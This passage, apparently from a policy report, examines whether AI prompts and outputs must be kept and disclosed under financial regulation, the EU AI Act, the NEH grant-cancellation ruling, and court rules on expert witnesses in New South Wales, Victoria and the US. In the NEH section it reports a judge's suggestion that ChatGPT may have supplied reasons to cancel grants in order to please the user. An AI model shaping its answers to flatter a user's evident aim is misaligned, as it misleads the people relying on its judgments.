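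FINRA wouldn't need the prompts to prove that the procedure was deficient, because the document itself lacks the required elements. The chat log would help FINRA judge whether the officer took care. It might show that the officer fully described the firm's business and carefully checked each draft, or that the officer cut the missing elements after the chatbot suggested them. Without the log, FINRA would have only the officer's recollection of the drafting.

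### What regulators have decided so far

FINRA told its 2025 conference that its lawyers had asked the SEC whether AI output is a record, according to *FINRA Updates* from Smarsh, a company that sells archiving software. In July 2026, Saurack found that neither regulator had answered. FINRA holds that its rules apply to AI as they do to any other tool.

FINRA's suggestions about logs are more specific. FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, describes ongoing monitoring of prompts and outputs, which "may include" storing logs of both and tracking which model version the firm used and when. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes that the report was FINRA's first to discuss the risks of AI agents. One risk is that an agent's work can be hard to audit, because an outcome can be hard to trace through many steps of reasoning. FINRA suggests that firms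 consider how to track what their agents do and decide.

*Emerging Trend in GenAI* (Ruppert, January 2026), a post by a senior FINRA official, describes six types of agent that firms were starting to explore, including agents that execute trades and agents that watch for market manipulation. The post ends with a disclaimer that it creates no new requirements and does not reinterpret existing ones. FINRA's 2027 report, published on 7 December 2026, goes a little further. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that a quarter of member firms have told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share a year earlier, and that FINRA's suggested practices for agents include detailed activity logs. Because these are only suggestions, an examiner who found no logs would have to rely on the older rules to cite the firm.

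The SEC may narrow those rules. It has scheduled two recordkeeping proposals for October 2026 and labelled both "deregulatory". ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reports that one would clarify or remove the phrase "business as such".

The industry wants much more. SIFMA, the main trade association for broker-dealers and asset managers, asks the SEC in *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules* (2025) to exclude all inputs to and outputs from AI tools, arguing that they aren't communications between natural persons. Read literally, this would cover a chatbot's conversations with customers as well as the compliance officer's prompts, so a firm might have no duty to keep a copy of bad advice its chatbot gave a customer. SIFMA would leave the duty to supervise in place and let firms keep whatever they choose.

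Lawyers are telling firms to treat logs of prompts and outputs as business records. Saurack recommends this at least for AI use that involves customer information, and suggests sending business use through approved platforms that log it. Under that policy, the compliance officer would have broken the firm's rules by opening a personal account. If the officer had used the approved tool, it would have kept the exchange.

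### Hospitals and the EU

Hospitals face a similar question about the legal medical record. Software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note also leaves a transcript, and tools that support diagnosis leave prompts, confidence scores and alternative recommendations. James Flynn and Alaap Shah, lawyers at Epstein Becker Green, which advises health systems, would keep much of this out of the record. Flynn asks whether an output materially informed or documented a clinical decision. Shah would put content that a clinician has reviewed in the record, leave drafts and advice to a retention policy, and keep system logs in a separate technical file. Flynn warns that keeping too much creates exposure in litigation, and that surplus AI material would "muddy" the narrative in the clinical note. That is sensible advice for a hospital that expects lawsuits, but a patient's lawyer might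 be most interested in a recommendation that the software made and the doctor rejected. Whether that recommendation survives depends on how the hospital classifies it.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that assess a person's creditworthiness, to be designed to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require both the provider and the organisation using the system to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and financial institutions must keep them with the documents that financial law already requires. Regulators can ask for the logs, but nobody files them routinely. The Act states the purposes of the logs, such as spotting risks and monitoring the system, but for most systems doesn't specify their contents, so a system might comply without saving every prompt in full. An AI tool that only drafts a supervisory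 procedure would not normally be high-risk. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the logging duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### For and against keeping without filing

Volume is the best argument for leaving transcripts with the firm. In SIFMA's *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026), an informal survey of members, large firms reported keeping 28 million communications on a typical weekday. SIFMA's annual total of more than a trillion is an arithmetic error, since 250 working days would give about 7 billion, but even that is more than any regulator could read. An examiner with a question about one procedure can ask for the few exchanges behind it, while the customer details and business plans in the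 rest stay at the firm.

Broker-dealers in the survey spend between $80,000 and about $37 million a year on storage. Forty-four percent of firms had never permanently deleted communications they had judged unnecessary, even where they had a policy on destroying documents. SIFMA blames vague rules and fear of enforcement. The uncertainty about prompts gives firms the same reason to keep everything. SIFMA has an interest in making the burden look heavy, but the reluctance to delete is believable.

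The archive rules also protect against tampering. An author could edit a transcript before filing it, but one that went straight into a compliant archive either can't be altered or carries a record of the changes.

A firm can't produce a conversation that its archive never captured. Since 2022 the SEC has pursued firms whose staff did business by text message and other unapproved channels, which left the firms without copies. SIFMA counts more than 90 cases and over $2.2 billion in penalties. These firms were heavily regulated and knew they had to keep records, but their employees still used their own phones. A personal chatbot account is just as convenient, and the employee may not think of the exchange as correspondence.

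Two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, objected that the cases revealed only violations of the retention rules or other administrative rules. The absence of other violations is weak evidence that the missing messages didn't matter, because it is hard to find misconduct in messages that the firm doesn't have. Diamond and Sheridan think the SEC's present leadership is unlikely to seek large penalties from firms that don't treat AI use as creating records, which gives firms less reason to stop staff from using personal accounts.

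A retained log is also useful only if somebody asks for it. FINRA asked about the compliance officer's work because the procedure had visible gaps. If the procedure had looked complete but rested on a misreading of the law, an examiner would have had no more reason to request the log than an inspector in the painkiller trial. A firm could make a request more likely by noting on the finished document that an AI system drafted it and where the log is, but the SEC's retention rules don't require this.

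The retention periods don't match either. If the firm wrote its procedure in 2026 and used it until 2036, it would have to keep the procedure until 2039. Even if the prompts counted as communications, the firm could delete them in 2029. If it did, an examiner who discovered the flaw in 2032 would find the procedure and every later revision, but not the conversation that produced it.

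## Humanities grants cancelled with ChatGPT

In March 2025 a government employee used ChatGPT to help choose which federal humanities grants to cancel. The people who lost their grants learned that ChatGPT had been used only by suing, whereas drug companies and brokerage firms answer to the government for how they use AI.

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US agency that funds research, museums, archives and teaching in subjects such as history and literature. In early April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body that President Trump created to cut spending, chose which grants to cancel. Three scholarly associations led by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) sued, and so did the Authors Guild and seven writers and scholars. Colleen McMahon,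 a federal judge in Manhattan, decided both cases on 7 May 2026. Her ruling, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026), describes how the cancellations worked, based on e-mails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

### One prompt, 1,162 times

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". NEH staff rated each grant awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable. On 12 March two DOGE staff, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders. Neither had worked in government or judged humanities projects before joining the administration. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "gay" and sorted grants under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad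 Grants".

Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that NEH staff had rated not applicable. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant from the agency's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a factual answer of under 120 characters that began with yes or no. He didn't tell ChatGPT what DEI meant, and he testified that he didn't know how it understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

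ACLS (2026) published a list of court exhibits that includes another instruction, omitted from the ruling, for ChatGPT not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description". Yet two of the answers quoted in the ruling contain those phrases, so either ChatGPT didn't follow the instruction or Fox didn't include it every time.

Press counts differ slightly from the court documents. Rogelberg (2026), in the Fortune article *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum’s HVAC*, gives 1,163 descriptions, probably because the last entry is in row 1163 of the spreadsheet, although the first is in row 2.

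| | Court documents | Rogelberg |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions run through ChatGPT | 1,162 | 1,163 |
| Grants flagged as DEI | 1,057 | 1,057 |
| Grants on DOGE's lists to cancel | about 1,477 | not given |
| Grants from the Biden years kept | about 40 | 42 |

ChatGPT therefore answered yes for about nine in ten descriptions. Roughly 400 other grants on the lists had no DEI label, and McMahon found that DOGE cancelled them because the Biden administration had awarded them. The grants left in place were mostly for archival projects, such as the papers of George Washington and Albert Einstein.

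### What the termination letters left out

One version of the letter said the recipient's grant "no longer effectuates the agency's needs and priorities" and materially failed to comply with its terms. It also said NEH was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda. The letter didn't mention DEI, DOGE or ChatGPT. It carried the typed signature of Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, but DOGE staff had drafted it, added the signature and sent it from an outside e-mail address.

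The claim about compliance was unfounded, because DOGE never checked whether any recipient had broken the terms of a grant. The prompt revealed the test that DOGE did apply. It included the words "at all" and did not define DEI, so almost any project about people could meet it.

A reader could have guessed from the prompt that ChatGPT would flag too many grants, but would need its answers to see that it treated similar projects differently. It flagged a project to digitise radio recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra on the grounds that sharing "valuable cultural heritage" promotes inclusion. It flagged an edition of ancient Roman laws because it would contribute to understanding Roman history. The High Point Museum in North Carolina lost part of a $349,000 grant for new heating and air conditioning, which ChatGPT had flagged on the grounds that it would help give "diverse audiences" access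 to the collections. Rogelberg found 11 grants for this kind of equipment in the spreadsheet, of which ChatGPT had flagged two.

Some of those differences involved race. ChatGPT answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans and no for a programme in which veterans and others in West Texas would discuss war literature. McMahon found that in hundreds of cases the only reason ChatGPT gave was that a project concerned a particular race, sex or other protected characteristic.

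The plaintiffs needed e-mails and testimony to establish who made the decisions, because the prompt and the answers could not show this. McDonald received the lists with a column headed "DEI Rationale" and didn't know that ChatGPT had written the reasons, but he noticed that some of them made no sense. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a grant when the stated reason showed no DEI component, but added that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. Telling McDonald about the prompt would probably have changed little, since he had already seen the problem and could not, in practice, stop the cancellations.

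### How the prompts came out

When a plaintiff challenges an agency's decision, the agency normally gives the court its administrative record. The government first produced 27 documents, which contained nothing about keyword searches or AI and didn't explain how anyone had selected the grants to cancel. On 18 December 2025 McMahon ruled that this record was incomplete. Four days later McMahon (2025), in *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, called it "far from complete" and found that the government had not made a good-faith search of the files of everyone involved.

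McMahon ordered the government to produce all relevant unprivileged material by 16 January 2026 and to make four officials available for questioning under oath by the end of that month, according to a later Southern District of New York opinion, *The Authors Guild v. NEH* (2026). The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, including the prompts, the answers and the keyword list. McMahon later wrote that someone had misrepresented the first record to the court as complete.

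One copy of the spreadsheet of reasons has an administrative record number, NEH_AR_000024, so the government's first production may have included the reasons without any sign that a chatbot had written them. A reader of that copy could easily have mistaken them for the judgments of NEH's staff.

### The ruling and the government's defence

McMahon held the cancellations unlawful on three grounds. They violated the First Amendment because DOGE had punished recipients for viewpoints it associated with DEI or for their perceived association with the Biden administration. They violated equal protection because DOGE had sorted projects by race, religion, sex and similar characteristics. They also exceeded DOGE's powers because Congress had given NEH's chair authority over the grants.

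The ruling relied on the prompts more for some findings than for others. McMahon described the question about DEI as "a purely ideological filter" and used it as evidence of viewpoint discrimination. She would probably have reached that conclusion without it. In July 2025, before anyone outside the government knew that ChatGPT had been used, she had already found that the plaintiffs were likely to win on free speech, and the government later conceded that it had cancelled grants for their perceived relation to DEI. The equal-protection finding depended much more on discovery. ACLS and its partners added that claim after seeing the evidence, and its main support was ChatGPT's answers, the keyword list and Fox's testimony. The finding about DOGE's powers also needed discovery, but it rested mostly on e-mails and testimony about who had overruled whom.

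The government argued that it was carrying out a new president's lawful priorities and had no duty to fund every kind of speech. McMahon accepted that an administration can set priorities for future grants. But the law that created NEH directs it to support work on minority and tribal cultures, so DOGE had treated subjects that Congress singled out for support as disqualifying. McMahon rejected the government's arguments that McDonald had made the final decision and that the dispute belonged in a court for contract claims.

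The government argued that any discrimination came from ChatGPT and that Fox had used its answers only as an "intermediary step". McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool and written the question, Fox had copied the reasons into his lists word for word, and the government couldn't name one grant he had kept despite ChatGPT's answer. Her reasoning would apply to any agency that copies an AI system's reasons into an official decision.

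She also suggested, on weaker grounds, that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that DOGE wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them to please the user. That would be possible if Fox had put all the descriptions into one long conversation, but in separate conversations ChatGPT would normally process only one request at a time. The ruling leaves out which he did and which model version he used. A full transcript would show both. In either case, the wording of the question is enough to explain most of the yes answers.

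The court ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices but did not order it to pay the grants, because a claim for money may belong in the contract court. NEH has begun restoring the grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026).

### Would the prompts be in an ordinary administrative record?

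These plaintiffs had constitutional claims, and they obtained sworn testimony as well as documents. Many challenges to agency decisions rest only on the Administrative Procedure Act, under which a court usually reviews only the agency's record.

In her December ruling, McMahon defined that record as everything the agency's decision-makers "directly or indirectly considered". Fox's prompts fit this definition because the answers went straight into the lists of grants to cancel. Under a narrower definition like FDA's, the government could have argued that McDonald, whose name was on the letters, relied only on the lists and never saw the prompts.

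At least one judge has ordered an agency to add AI material to its record. Massachusetts had sued over cancelled federal grants, and Young (2025), in *Order on Motion to Complete the Administrative Record*, granted the state's request on "AI Use" without giving reasons. He refused a request for metadata, the automatically recorded data about when and how a file was created, which can show whether officials wrote a reason before or after deciding. He left the state free to seek the metadata through discovery on its other claims.

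An agency compiles its own record, and courts normally presume that it does this properly. McMahon had reason to doubt this because the 27 documents did not explain how the grants were chosen for cancellation. If they had included a plausible memo about NEH's priorities, the plaintiffs would have found it harder to persuade her to look further. Her final ruling did not decide the Administrative Procedure Act claims, because recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on whether her court could hear them in grant cases.

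### The privilege for internal deliberations

Agencies can also withhold some documents under the deliberative-process privilege, which protects advice, opinions and drafts that officials exchange before a decision, so that they can speak frankly. It doesn't normally cover plain facts, and a court can override it if the need for the evidence is strong enough. In *Oceana v. Ross* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that deliberative documents aren't part of the administrative record, so an agency need not list the ones it leaves out unless there are signs of bad faith. If a court following that ruling treated prompts as deliberative, a plaintiff might never learn that they existed.

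Whether a prompt counts as deliberation should depend on its content. An official who asks a chatbot for the best arguments against cancelling a grant is deliberating, just as if they had asked a colleague. If such questions became public, officials might stop asking them, which is the harm the deliberative process privilege exists to prevent.

Fox's prompt was different because it set a test, which he applied to 1,162 grants, and contained no advice or opinion. Young drew a similar distinction when he ordered the government to add its termination forms to the record in the Massachusetts case, writing that "'Guidance' is not 'deliberation'". ChatGPT's answers look more like advice, but an agency generally loses the privilege for advice that it adopts as its official reason. The government could have replied that its letters never cited those answers, but that would have meant admitting that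 the letters didn't give the real reason.

The government withheld some documents as privileged and listed them in a log, but it handed over the prompts and the spreadsheets. By 2 February 2026 the judge was calling what remained of the privilege dispute "piddling", according to Law360's *The Authors Guild et al v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026).

### When a prompt is a federal record

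More than a year after the cancellations, the National Archives issued a memo on AI materials that explains when federal staff must keep their prompts. A prompt is likely to be a federal record if someone saves it in an agency system and either circulates it to colleagues or uses it for official purposes beyond personal convenience. AI answers are records if staff save them in an agency system and use them for official business. Rough queries that lead nowhere usually aren't records.

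Under this test, ChatGPT's answers would clearly be records, since Fox put them in lists that he sent to NEH. The prompts would probably qualify too, because they were in a spreadsheet that he used to choose the grants. They might not have qualified if he had typed them into ChatGPT's website and copied out only the answers, because the National Archives says that an agency has not necessarily "received" information that a company such as OpenAI stores on its own platform. Whether a prompt becomes a record could therefore depend on how an official uses ChatGPT.

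Even a prompt that counts as a record may not be kept for long. The memo says that some AI records are "intermediary", meaning that staff use them to create a later record, and that agencies may destroy them once that record exists. An agency could classify the prompts behind a cancellation list as intermediary and delete them the day it finished the list. It would still have to preserve evidence if it expected a lawsuit, but the NEH case suggests that failing to do so may have few consequences.

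Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had all used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, and ACLS (2026) says this violated the Federal Records Act. ACLS and its partners asked for sanctions. McMahon criticised the officials' practices but refused to impose sanctions, because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and hadn't shown that anyone meant to deprive them of evidence.

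### Freedom-of-information requests

Freedom-of-information requests can bring ChatGPT logs to light without a lawsuit or a stated reason. In March 2025 the magazine New Scientist published ChatGPT exchanges of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, obtained from his department under the Freedom of Information Act. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. The department had refused a request for his whole history, which mixed personal and official use, but granted a narrower one for prompts he had written as a minister. Later that year journalists in Washington state obtained thousands of pages of city officials' ChatGPT logs under the state's public records law.

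A request for Fox's prompts would have faced more obstacles. The US government maintains that DOGE isn't an agency under the federal Freedom of Information Act, so a requester would have done better to ask NEH or the General Services Administration, which formally employed Fox and Cavanaugh. Either could have cited the exemption for internal deliberations. The requester would also have needed to suspect that a chatbot was involved, and nothing in the letters suggested one was.

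The National Archives' memo does recognise one situation in which agencies may want to keep prompts. Staff who use AI to search for records in response to a request may need to save the prompts in the case file, because the agency might later have to prove to a judge that it searched properly.

### Should agencies follow the rules they set for applicants?

An applicant in the same position would have similar reasons to keep its prompts, and it could fairly expect the agency to keep its own. Suppose FDA required the painkiller company to submit its prompts, and an FDA reviewer then asked an agent to find weaknesses in the application. Under the National Archives' memo, FDA might be allowed to delete the reviewer's prompts once the review was finished. Under FDA's definition of the administrative record, a court might never see them, even though the company had to submit its own.

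There are reasons to treat the company and the officials differently. The company wants permission to sell a product and has to show that it works. Officials need room to test arguments they may later drop, and they must give reasons for their final decision that a court can examine. But that safeguard fails when the stated reasons aren't the real ones, as in the NEH letters. Regulators also expect more of private parties. Brokerage firms have paid heavy fines for failing to keep messages, while the court imposed no sanctions on the officials who used Signal.

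A fair rule would set separate requirements for keeping records and disclosing them. Agencies should keep every prompt and answer they use to decide someone's application or grant until the time for a challenge has passed. This should include records they regard as deliberative, because a judge can't rule on a privilege claim over something that no longer exists. When an agency asks an AI system the same question about many people, it should also send each of them the question and the answer about their own case.

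This would have added a few lines to each NEH cancellation letter. The High Point Museum would have learned that it was losing money for air conditioning because ChatGPT had connected the equipment with diverse audiences, and it could have disputed that reason.

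## The New South Wales court rule on experts who use AI

The plaintiffs in the NEH case saw the ChatGPT prompts only after a judge ordered the government to produce more documents. The Supreme Court of New South Wales, the highest court in Australia's most populous state, has a rule set in advance that specifically mentions prompts. The rule is in Practice Note SC Gen 23, which gives directions to everyone involved in a case there and took effect on 3 February 2025. Chief Justice Andrew Bell signed it, and the text is in the NSW Government's *Government Gazette of the State of New South Wales* (2025).

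### Permission before use

An expert witness gives a court an opinion on a specialist matter, such as why a building collapsed. In New South Wales an expert may not use generative AI to draft or prepare any part of a report without prior leave, which means the court's permission. The application must identify:

- the proposed use
- the program and its version, and whether it is open-source or closed-source or has privacy or confidentiality settings
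- the benefit the expert expects
- any documents the expert proposes to give the program

The practice note contains no test for deciding these applications. The court allows AI-made exhibits to an affidavit only "in exceptional cases", but that phrase doesn't appear in the part about experts. An expert with a sensible plan may therefore have a better chance of approval.

The rule covers analysis as well as writing. The court's examples include using generative AI to analyse sound or video, query very large data sets or run statistical analyses. An expert therefore couldn't avoid the rule by calling an agent a drafting tool, as a drug company might try to do under FDA's draft guidance. Software that only corrects spelling, transcribes, translates or formats is exempt, as are ordinary search engines and dedicated legal research tools. The rule is also limited to generative AI. A model that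 scores a prisoner's risk of reoffending doesn't generate text or images, so an expert could probably rely on it without asking the court.

Requiring leave in advance suits chatbots better than agents. An expert who plans to upload ten documents to a chatbot can list them in the application, whereas an agent with access to a database chooses which files to open as it works. The expert could name the whole database, but the judge would learn little from that.

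In professional negligence cases and some workplace injury cases, a party needs its expert report at or before the start of the lawsuit, when there is no judge to ask for permission to use AI. If the report was prepared with AI, the party must ask at the first procedural hearing for leave to rely on it.

### Kept and annexed

An expert who gets leave must state in the report which parts were prepared with AI or draw on its output, and name the program and version. The expert must also "keep records" and explain in an annexure how they used the tool. The court's examples are the prompts, any default values and any variables the expert set. If a professional code regulates the use of AI, the expert must attach the code too.

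The court requires experts to keep a record of their AI use and annex it to their reports. The judge and the other side therefore receive the record with the opinion, without first having to suspect a problem. The court can waive the duty, for example if it finds the record "voluminous or unnecessary". The waiver seems to cover keeping the record as well as annexing it. A judge who spares an expert from attaching 3,000 pages should therefore order the expert to keep them, or there may be nothing to check if a dispute arises.

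The examples all concern what a person puts into the program, which is level 3 on the disclosure scale. If the statistician in the painkiller trial repeated the analysis as an expert witness in New South Wales, with the court's leave, the annexure would contain the request to choose a suitable method. It should also contain the system prompt, since that was an instruction to the agent too. It is less clear whether it would contain the three discarded analyses. They are part of how the statistician used the tool, but an expert who followed the examples could leave them out in good faith.

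The opposing lawyer would still be better placed than FDA's reviewer. A lawyer who reads the prompt "choose a suitable method" could ask how many methods the agent tried, and the statistician would have to answer under oath. Some journals also mention prompts in their rules, but their authors don't face cross-examination.

The waiver for voluminous records is the weakest part of the design. Long agent runs produce the longest records and offer the most opportunities to try an analysis and drop it. If judges routinely waive the duty for agents, the rule will work best for short chatbot exchanges, where it is least needed.

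### Stricter treatment of witnesses

An affidavit is a written statement of facts that a person swears or affirms is true. The court restricts AI use most in affidavits, witness statements and character references, less in expert reports, and least in lawyers' written arguments.

| Document | Generative AI for the content | What the author must state |
|---|---|---|
| Affidavit, witness statement or character reference | Forbidden, apart from merely preparatory work | That he or she did not use it |
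| Expert report | Allowed with prior leave | The parts, program, version, prompts and settings |
| Written argument | Allowed | That every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant |

The court's reason is that a witness's statement should reflect that person's own knowledge. Nobody may use AI to strengthen, dilute or rephrase it. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Court user guidelines to support safe use of AI*, a chapter of a report on AI in Victoria's courts, adds that suggested words may "infect recollection". A polished statement can also hide that a witness doesn't understand the questions or needs help in court.

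Disclosing prompts would be a poor remedy when a chatbot has influenced an ordinary witness's evidence. An expert's opinion rests on data and methods, so another expert who has the prompts and the data can go over the work again. An ordinary witness testifies from memory. If a chatbot's wording has altered that memory, the chat log may show when that happened but can't restore what the witness remembered before.

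Critics point out that lawyers have always drafted affidavits for their clients. Eastern Community Legal Centre told the commission that accuracy is the issue, whoever or whatever does the drafting. Michael Legg, a law professor, replies that lawyers have duties of candour and honesty and chatbots do not. Even with those duties in place, Western Australia's Supreme Court returned to oral evidence in civil cases because judges doubted that written statements reflected witnesses' own words.

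New South Wales has changed its court rules and forms to support the ban. Anyone who makes an affidavit now declares on oath or affirmation that they did not generate it with AI, and risks legal penalties for lying.

### The review and the other courts

The court first issued the practice note in November 2024 and softened it before it took effect. The NSW Land and Environment Court's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* (2025), an early version, bars people from entering subpoenaed documents into any generative AI program. The final Supreme Court text allows this on a closed platform that keeps the material confidential, uses it only for that case and doesn't train models on it. Lawyers had raised the problem in writing and at a briefing, according to the Supreme Court of NSW's *AI Practice Note* (2025). None of the changes it lists concerned expert reports.

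In November 2025 the Chief Justice opened a review of the note, SC Gen 23, and invited lawyers to comment by 18 December (Bell 2025, *Use of Generative AI*). He said the note is reviewed periodically because the technology is developing rapidly. The Law Society of NSW's *Court Protocols on AI* (2026), current at 14 May 2026, still lists SC Gen 23. UNSW's *GenAI use in litigation* (2026), which also covers Victorian rules from May 2026, marks the note as "currently under review". So in mid-2026 experts were still working under the January 2025 text.

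Any amendment the Supreme Court makes to the note will also apply in the District Court, which adopted the note from the day it took effect, and in the Local Court, which adopted it from 12 January 2026. The Land and Environment Court has its own version. UNSW lists the state's Civil and Administrative Tribunal, Industrial Relations Commission and Personal Injury Commission among the bodies that have adopted the Supreme Court's note.

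### Deterrence and concealment

Law Firms Australia, which represents large firms, told the Victorian commission that if an expert discloses using AI, also having to apply for permission might add time and cost out of proportion to the risk. Judges of the federal family court said experts were under pressure to work quickly, and thought AI might relieve some of that pressure. An expert who has to pay a lawyer to apply for permission may decide to do the work by hand, even if AI would have searched the documents more thoroughly.

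The rule could also discourage experts from disclosing that they used AI. An expert who admits using a chatbot without the court's leave gives the other side grounds to object to the report, while one who says nothing may never be caught. The practice note states no specific penalty for failing to apply for leave. Some breaches will be innocent, because ordinary office software now includes AI and, as the commission heard, people often don't know they are using it.

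The court was cautious because generative AI can invent references and reproduce biased or outdated data. The practice note adds that programs may store what a user types and draw on it to answer other people, and that public chatbots may not protect confidential or privileged material. Bell considers AI one of the biggest challenges facing the justice system, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Civil litigation practice and Gen AI* (2025). The state's Law Society welcomed the practice note, and Victoria's bar association wanted Victorian courts to require leave too, so that reports would reflect an expert's own reasoning and words.

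Confidentiality is the best argument for requiring experts to get leave before they use AI, because later disclosure can't undo an upload. That argument doesn't apply to analysis of public data. There, the requirement to annex the prompts would be enough on its own, and experts who could use AI freely on that condition would have much less reason to hide their prompts.

### Victoria's preference for guidance

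Victoria's judges rejected requiring experts to get the court's leave before using AI. Representatives of its Supreme Court told the commission that experts in several fields already used AI and that there was "no appetite" for making them apply. The Supreme Court of Victoria (2026) issued a practice note on 14 May 2026, replacing guidelines from 2024. It allows AI in court documents, including expert reports. Experts must exercise "particular caution" and follow the existing codes for expert evidence. People must check AI content themselves and be ready to identify which passages AI produced and explain how they verified them. The court can order them to provide more information.

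A separate Victorian note on expert evidence in criminal trials goes further. Experts must disclose any use of AI that helped to generate or express their opinion, and identify possible biases in the tool. They must also describe whether and how anyone has validated their method. These duties apply to AI in general, so they would cover the reoffending model that an expert in New South Wales could probably use without leave. The commission recommended aligning the code for civil trials with the note.

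Neither Victorian note requires experts to keep their prompts. An expert there could delete the conversation after finishing the report and, if the judge asked, describe it from memory, like the compliance officer with the personal ChatGPT account. Victoria has therefore removed the reason to conceal AI use, but it has also given up the evidence a court could use to check the expert's account.

Disclosure without prior permission has support elsewhere. Canada's Federal Court requires experts to disclose AI use in their reports. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports a similar instruction in November 2026, in line with a recommendation by the UK's Civil Justice Council.

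### Proposed Rule 707 in the United States

US federal judges already test expert testimony under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires sufficient facts and reliable methods that are reliably applied. The rule covers experts who rely on AI, but it may not cover AI output that a party offers without an expert, for instance through a technician who typed in a question and printed the answer. *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, an analysis by the law firm Proskauer, gives the example of a malpractice case in which an AI report concludes that a doctor missed a diagnosis. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the Rule 702 standards to AI output offered without an expert.

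The advisory committee that drafts evidence rules voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal; the Justice Department dissented. The committee then held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Some commenters said there was no problem yet to solve, while the American Civil Liberties Union and others replied that parties were already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

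The committee rewrote the proposal in May 2026. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), by the committee's chair, the federal judge Jesse Furman, describes the new version. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances other proof could suffice, such as convincing validation tests. The party would also have to give its opponent reasonable notice.

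The draft's explanatory note comes closest to addressing transcripts. Under the note, judges would usually review what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output. They would also consider whether the opponent had received information similar to what a human expert would have to disclose. A party that had deleted its logs would therefore have a harder time getting the output admitted, even though the draft contains no express duty to keep or file prompts. This is a sensible incentive, since a missing record would disadvantage the party that wants to use the evidence.

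The committee did not put the new version out for comment and planned to consult technology experts in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no form of the rule could take effect for more than three years. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, a letter from an advocacy group, describes an October symposium on whether the rule is needed at all. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since reported that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

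Even if the rule took effect, it would cover only AI evidence offered without an expert, so it wouldn't apply to the kind of experts New South Wales regulates. In US federal court, a party that wants the prompts behind an expert's testimony has to request them in discovery, and judges have already ruled on whether an expert must hand them over.

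## Expert witnesses' prompts in two US cases

No nationwide US rule requires experts to ask permission to use AI or to attach their prompts to a report, as experts in New South Wales must. The other side has to find out that an expert used AI and then ask for the prompts. In a Connecticut case, Shell began seeking the prompts of an environmental group's expert in 2025 and was still waiting for them in early December 2026. In a Texas case, lawyers for the victims of an explosion got an engineer's ChatGPT conversations in three hours.

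### What US experts must disclose

Under Rule 26, a hired expert gives the other side a signed report without waiting for a request. The report must contain every opinion the expert will express, "the basis and reasons for them", and the facts or data the expert considered. If a party leaves out required information, it normally can't use that information, or even the expert, at trial. The other side can seek further material through discovery, for instance at a deposition, where lawyers question a witness under oath before trial.

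Rule 26 also protects drafts of the report and most communications between experts and the lawyers who hired them. The committee that added this protection in 2010 explained that the other side may still ask how an expert developed an opinion, what the opinion is based on, and what the expert discussed with anyone other than those lawyers. The rule doesn't mention prompts, so judges have to decide whether to treat them as part of the basis of an opinion or as drafts.

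### A historian's sieve

The Conservation Law Foundation, a Boston environmental group, sued Shell and other companies in 2021 over a fuel terminal on the New Haven waterfront. It argues that the operators failed to prepare the site for rising seas and stronger storms, which could wash oil and toxic chemicals into nearby neighbourhoods. Shell calls the claims unfounded and wants regulators to deal with them (Clark, 2026, *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI*). The case, originally Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil, is now called Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon Enterprises.

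The Foundation hired Naomi Oreskes, a Harvard historian of science known for her work on how fossil fuel companies manufactured doubt about climate change. She was asked to determine from Shell's internal records what the company knew about the risks and when. Shell had handed over more documents than she could easily read, so her research assistant Alexander Kaurov, a computational scientist, used AI to find the relevant ones.

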